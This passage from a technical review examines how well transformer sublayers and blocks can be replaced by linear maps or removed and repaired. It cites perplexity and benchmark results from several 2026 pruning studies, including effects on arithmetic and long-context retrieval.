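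Balogh also measured how much the negative log-probability of the correct next token rose at each position. In block 12 of GPT-2 Medium, the median rise was a negligible 0.003, but for 5% of tokens it was at least 0.45, which lowers the probability of the correct token by more than a third. Those tokens alone add at least 0.0225 to the average loss, enough to raise perplexity by 2.3%. Balogh reports that replacing any one sublayer between blocks 2 and 15 raises perplexity by 1.6% to 2.5%. The worst 5% of tokens can therefore account for roughly all of the increase, with small gains and losses at the other tokens nearly cancelling.

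Averages like $R^2$ and the canonical correlations can hide such tokens because they weight each token by how far its update lies from the average, not by how much the prediction depends on it.

To exploit this unevenness, Balogh trained a gate for each sublayer, a simple classifier with $d+1$ parameters that uses the sublayer's input at each token to choose between the matrix and the full sublayer. In GPT-2 Medium, the gates sent 25% to 56% of tokens to the matrix while raising perplexity by less than 1%, and in 4 of 23 blocks perplexity fell slightly. Random routing could also keep the increase below 1%. If using the matrix for every token raises perplexity by 2%, using it for a random 40% of tokens should raise it by about 0.8%. The gates were poor at identifying which tokens needed the full sublayer. Given one token that needed it and one that did not, a gate ranked them correctly 54%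 to 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

### Context matters more than the word

The gates at first seemed to separate function words such as "the" from content words. Balogh tested this by splitting each input into the token's original embedding and the context added by earlier layers, then training a gate on each part. In block 23, the gate trained on context alone ranked pairs correctly 60.5% of the time, compared with 60.9% for the full input and 56.7% for the embedding alone. In block 12, the two parts differed by less than a percentage point, so this is weak evidence that the gates depend more on context than on the token itself.

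A second test was more convincing. Balogh listed 221 tokens for which using the matrix in block 12 instead of the full sublayer noticeably increased the average prediction error in one set of Wikipedia articles. Of the 149 that also appeared in a sample of other articles, only 47 still showed a noticeable increase, and for 40 the matrix gave better predictions than the full sublayer. The correlation between a token's average increase in the two sets was 0.04. Some of this instability may be noise, because an average over as few as ten occurrences is unreliable when rare large values dominate it. But in a separate analysis, 13 features of the token and its position, including frequency and part of speech, explained at most 1.3% of the variation in the increase.

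If the need for nonlinearity depends on context, the calibration text has to contain the difficult contexts, and the fit has to give them enough weight. A list of difficult words can't protect the model.

Balogh also replaced four feed-forward sublayers of GPT-2 Medium at once and fine-tuned the rest of the model on Wikipedia text. Perplexity on Wikipedia ended 10.2% below the original, or 13.5% below with longer training. In the control experiment, fine-tuning an unmodified model lowered perplexity by 14.8%, so the results don't support Balogh's claim that the 10.2% drop confirms the nonlinear parts had been harmful. A version with trained gates improved the most, by 17.3%.

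On LAMBADA, a collection of passages from fiction, the model with four matrices had a final perplexity 38.6% above the original model's. Balogh attributes the increase to fine-tuning on Wikipedia, but perplexity on LAMBADA was already 36.7% higher immediately after the replacement, before any fine-tuning. On Wikipedia, the source of the text used to fit the matrices, the replacement raised perplexity by 17.9%. NBL's attention matrices also worked worse on text from another source.

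### Weighting errors by their effect on the prediction

A better measure would weight each error by how much it changes the model's prediction. Su, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *Repair Changes Which Layers to Remove*, derived one for whole blocks. To compare it with the measures discussed so far, let $e_t$ be the error of a replacement at token $t$, and let $\Sigma$ be the covariance matrix of these errors. From the earlier formulas,

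$$\text{CCA score} = \operatorname{Tr}\big(C_{YY}^{-1}\,\Sigma\big), \qquad \mathrm{NMSE} = \frac{\operatorname{Tr}(\Sigma)}{\operatorname{Tr}(C_{YY})} .$$

CCA measures errors relative to the output's variance in each direction, and NMSE counts all directions in the same units. Su and colleagues use

$$\sum_t \big(g_t^\top e_t\big)^2 ,$$

where $g_t$ is the gradient of the model's loss with respect to the residual stream at token $t$. It shows how steeply the loss responds to a small change there. An error at right angles to $g_t$ adds nothing, even if it is large, while a tiny error along $g_t$ can add a lot at a sensitive token. Such differences could produce both the expensive good fits and the cheap bad ones that Whipp found. Because the formula pairs each token's error with that token's own gradient, it also counts rare but important tokens, which a covariance matrix averages away.

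The formula comes from approximating how far a small error moves the predicted probabilities, so it is less reliable for large errors. It requires one forward and one backward pass through the intact model. When Su and colleagues ranked blocks by ordinary squared error instead, the rankings were inconsistent across models. This is direct evidence against choosing layers by fit quality alone, although it concerns whole blocks and not single attention sublayers.

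### The best blocks to remove depend on the repair

Su and colleagues also tested how close the usual selection methods come to the best possible choice. They grouped the blocks of four models into pairs and measured the loss after removing each combination of up to six pairs (four in the largest model), about 53,000 pruned models in all. They did this once with deletion alone and once with ReplaceMe's repair, which fits one matrix to the combined effect of each run of consecutive removed blocks.

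With plain deletion, removing two nearby pairs usually did more damage than the sum of the damage from removing each alone. When four or more pairs were removed, the best choice was therefore always to spread the removals over two or three separate runs. With the repair, the best choice became a single long run, or one such run plus a shorter piece, because one matrix could compensate for the interactions inside a run. The table gives perplexities for Llama-3.1-8B, which scored 13.7 when intact.

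| Blocks removed | Best set for deletion, no repair | The same set, repaired | Run with the lowest cosine distance, repaired | Best set with repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 33.6 | 26.8 | 40.4 | 22.2 |
| 10 | 53.0 | 32.5 | 61.9 | 28.3 |
| 12 | 84.2 | 44.1 | 94.0 | 35.1 |

In all three rows, a run of blocks chosen by cosine distance and then repaired was worse than the best set of blocks without repair, so the choice of blocks mattered more than the matrix.

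These results also help explain why NBL got worse when Erdogan and colleagues recomputed the scores after each round of replacements. Su and colleagues also chose layers step by step, but they measured the actual loss of the repaired model at each step. Their search found the best set at every size they could check in the two Qwen3 models, and came within 0.2% of the best perplexity in Llama-3.1-8B and 3.4% in Gemma-3-4B. Step-by-step selection can therefore work well, so the CCA score is the more likely cause of NBL's decline. The comparison is indirect because one study replaced attention sublayers and the other replaced whole blocks.

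Adding up the performance losses from separately repaired runs predicted the combined loss well when two pairs were missing, but poorly when six were. Su and colleagues point out that each matrix is fitted on the assumption that the rest of the network is intact. NBL's matrices are fitted on the same assumption.

### Stable fits, changing choices

Whipp repeated the linear fits on *Moby-Dick* and on a book of mathematical puzzles. Within each model, the new $R^2$ values correlated with those from Wikipedia at 0.95 to 0.99 and shifted by 0.03 to 0.07 on average. The pattern across blocks is more stable than the individual values. GPT-2's block 10 had an $R^2$ of 0.67 in the main survey, 0.74 with twice as many tokens, and 0.43 on average when Whipp divided the text into five parts and tested on each in turn.

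Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Layer Redundancy*, seem to contradict this stability. They removed seven or nine whole blocks from three models with about 8 billion parameters each, choosing blocks either to minimize perplexity on web text or to maximize how strongly the model preferred the right answers to commonsense questions. The perplexity criterion mostly removed consecutive blocks in the middle and later parts of the models, while the question criterion removed blocks that were more spread out. For Qwen3-8B with nine blocks removed, the simplest selection method gave these averages.

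| Blocks chosen for | Perplexity on three text collections | Accuracy on six benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | 15.6 | 74.1 |
| Low perplexity on web text | 32.4 | 54.7 |
| Right answers to questions | 54,071 | 53.3 |

The second pruned model could hardly predict text at all, yet it answered multiple-choice questions about as well as the first.

Both findings can hold because they concern different quantities. A sublayer's $R^2$ depends only on the sublayer and its inputs, while the harm from removing a block depends on the task and on later layers. The harm can therefore change with the objective even if every activation stays the same. Hartman and colleagues define functional redundancy using the quantity that the model has to predict, and geometric redundancy using only the vectors before and after a layer.

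A third pruning study supports this explanation. In *Locality-Aware Redundancy Pruning for LLM Depth Compression*, Yun, Kim and colleagues (2026) chose blocks to remove by the cosine similarity between the vectors entering different layers. For Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, they got the same seven blocks from web text as from Wikipedia, and from 32 samples as from 512. Selection based on activations can therefore be very stable, but it isn't right for every purpose. On Llama-3.1-8B, their choice gave better accuracy than a method based on perplexity (57.2 against 49.4) but a much worse average perplexity (42.0 against 18.6).

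Whipp also fitted new matrices for each text. The stable profile means that each kind of text has a good matrix, not that one matrix works for all of them. Balogh's result on LAMBADA shows how large the difference can be.

Kim and colleagues changed the text and the objective together, and acknowledge that they cannot separate the effects. Whipp's replacement results suggest that the objective matters more, since replacing llama-160m's block 0 added 72 points on *Moby-Dick* and 76 on Wikipedia. But replacing block 3 added 40 points on *Moby-Dick* and 57 on Wikipedia, so the text has some influence too. Many sets of blocks may also be about equally good to remove. With the text and objective fixed, seven search methods that removed seven blocks from Qwen3-8B had no block in common. A change in which blocks are removed is therefore weak evidence that any one block's importance has changed.

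### Repairing models after removal

Two studies from late 2026 examined how much of the damage from removing whole blocks can be undone. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *PCC*, corrected 0.5% of the residual stream's components at each cut, about 20 out of 4,096. They picked the components that changed most across the removed blocks and gave each one its own scale factor and offset. In Llama-3-8B without seven blocks, this lowered perplexity from 57.8 to 27.7, close to the 25.4 achieved by a method that corrects every component. The intact model had a perplexity of 6.1.

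Most of the repairable loss in perplexity was thus in a few components with very large changes, which supports weighting by variance. Average accuracy on nine benchmarks rose from 55.7 to 59.5, against 66.5 for the intact model, but the score on the harder science questions of ARC-Challenge did not improve. Wang and colleagues also found that correcting some of the other components made the model's predictions worse. A fitted scale and offset should bring a component closer to its original values, so a smaller error does not always mean a better prediction.

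*What Breaks and What Comes Back* (Dhoka, Pandhare and colleagues, 2026) tested six abilities in four models with 1.2 to 1.7 billion parameters. The table shows how much of the original score two of the models kept after losing the blocks with the lowest Block Influence. Figures in brackets are corrected for guessing.

| Ability | Llama-3.2-1B, 2 of 16 blocks removed | Qwen2.5-1.5B, 7 of 28 blocks removed |
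|---|---|---|
| Calling functions | 0% | 0% |
| Mathematical word problems | 7% | 0% |
| Output in a required format | 6% | 4% |
| Following instructions | 43% | 20% |
| Refusing unsafe requests only | 75% (39%) | 80% (37%) |
| Exam questions | 76% (−5%) | 57% (24%) |

The pruned Llama answered the knowledge test at chance, though its score before correcting for guessing made its knowledge appear to survive. The intact model was not far above chance either, so the corrected figure is imprecise. Some failures were also in formatting, since a program could parse only 6% of the pruned Llama's function calls.

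Brief fine-tuning on a million tokens restored much of the lost performance, though mathematics generally recovered least. Dhoka and colleagues used 21 pilot runs to plan the training mixture, but training on an even mixture with the same total number of tokens worked at least as well and recovered more mathematics in three of the four models. The training data included questions of the same kind as the tests, so the recovery may not extend to other tasks.

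### Arithmetic and free answers

Multiple-choice tests can miss damage even when the scores are well above chance. *The Benchmark Illusion* (2026) selected questions that intact models could answer both with and without a list of choices. After pruning, the models often failed to produce the answer on their own but still picked it from the list. The eight benchmarks that Erdogan and colleagues used all have fixed answers, so they could not have revealed this kind of loss.

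*On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning* (2026) removed one layer at a time. Performance on mathematical word problems and programming collapsed when certain layers were removed, while summarization mostly held up. Small errors may add up over a long written solution, but removal also damaged arithmetic itself. Accuracy fell even when the researchers gave the models 200 simple arithmetic problems and scored only the first token of the answer. In Llama-3.1-8B, *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning* (2025) found that removals also hurt multiple-choice mathematics, with losses on MathQA from the early layers into the middle ones, a broader range than for the commonsense test HellaSwag.

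These experiments deleted whole layers without fitting a replacement. They show which abilities are fragile, but not how much smaller the loss would be if a matrix replaced attention.

### Attention over long texts

For attention sublayers, one encouraging result comes from *GatePrune*, which measured the perplexity of Llama-3.1-8B on complete books.

| Attention sublayers removed | 4,000 tokens of context | 64,000 tokens of context |
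|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.07 | 8.97 |
| 4 | 10.65 | 9.53 |
| 7 | 11.59 | 10.45 |

In the rows with removals, a data-driven method chose which sublayers to remove. The added perplexity is nearly the same for short and long contexts, and the paper concludes that the four removed sublayers are also redundant over long contexts.

However, perplexity is a weak test of retrieval because, like an average correlation, it can hide rare failures. Suppose one token in 64,000 requires the model to recall a name from much earlier, and removing attention lowers the probability of the right name from 0.9 to 0.001. The loss at that token rises by 6.8, but the average loss rises by only 0.0001 and perplexity by 0.01%, so the model could lose this ability without any visible change in the table.

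Tests of retrieval give more reason for caution. *AttentionRetriever* hid a sentence in a long document and counted the attention heads that gave it their highest weight. The count did not fall when the sentence was in the middle of the document, where language models often miss information. These heads evidently work over long distances. Most of the sublayers that retrieve well are in the half of the network that NBL replaces first.

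*Making Large Language Models Efficient Dense Retrievers*, which found that search models depend more on attention than on feed-forward sublayers, offers a reason. Removing attention hurt models that represent a text by its last token's vector more than models that average all tokens' vectors. The researchers suggest that without attention, information can't collect at the last token. A language model also predicts the next word from the last token's vector, so it depends on attention in the same way whenever the answer is earlier in the text.
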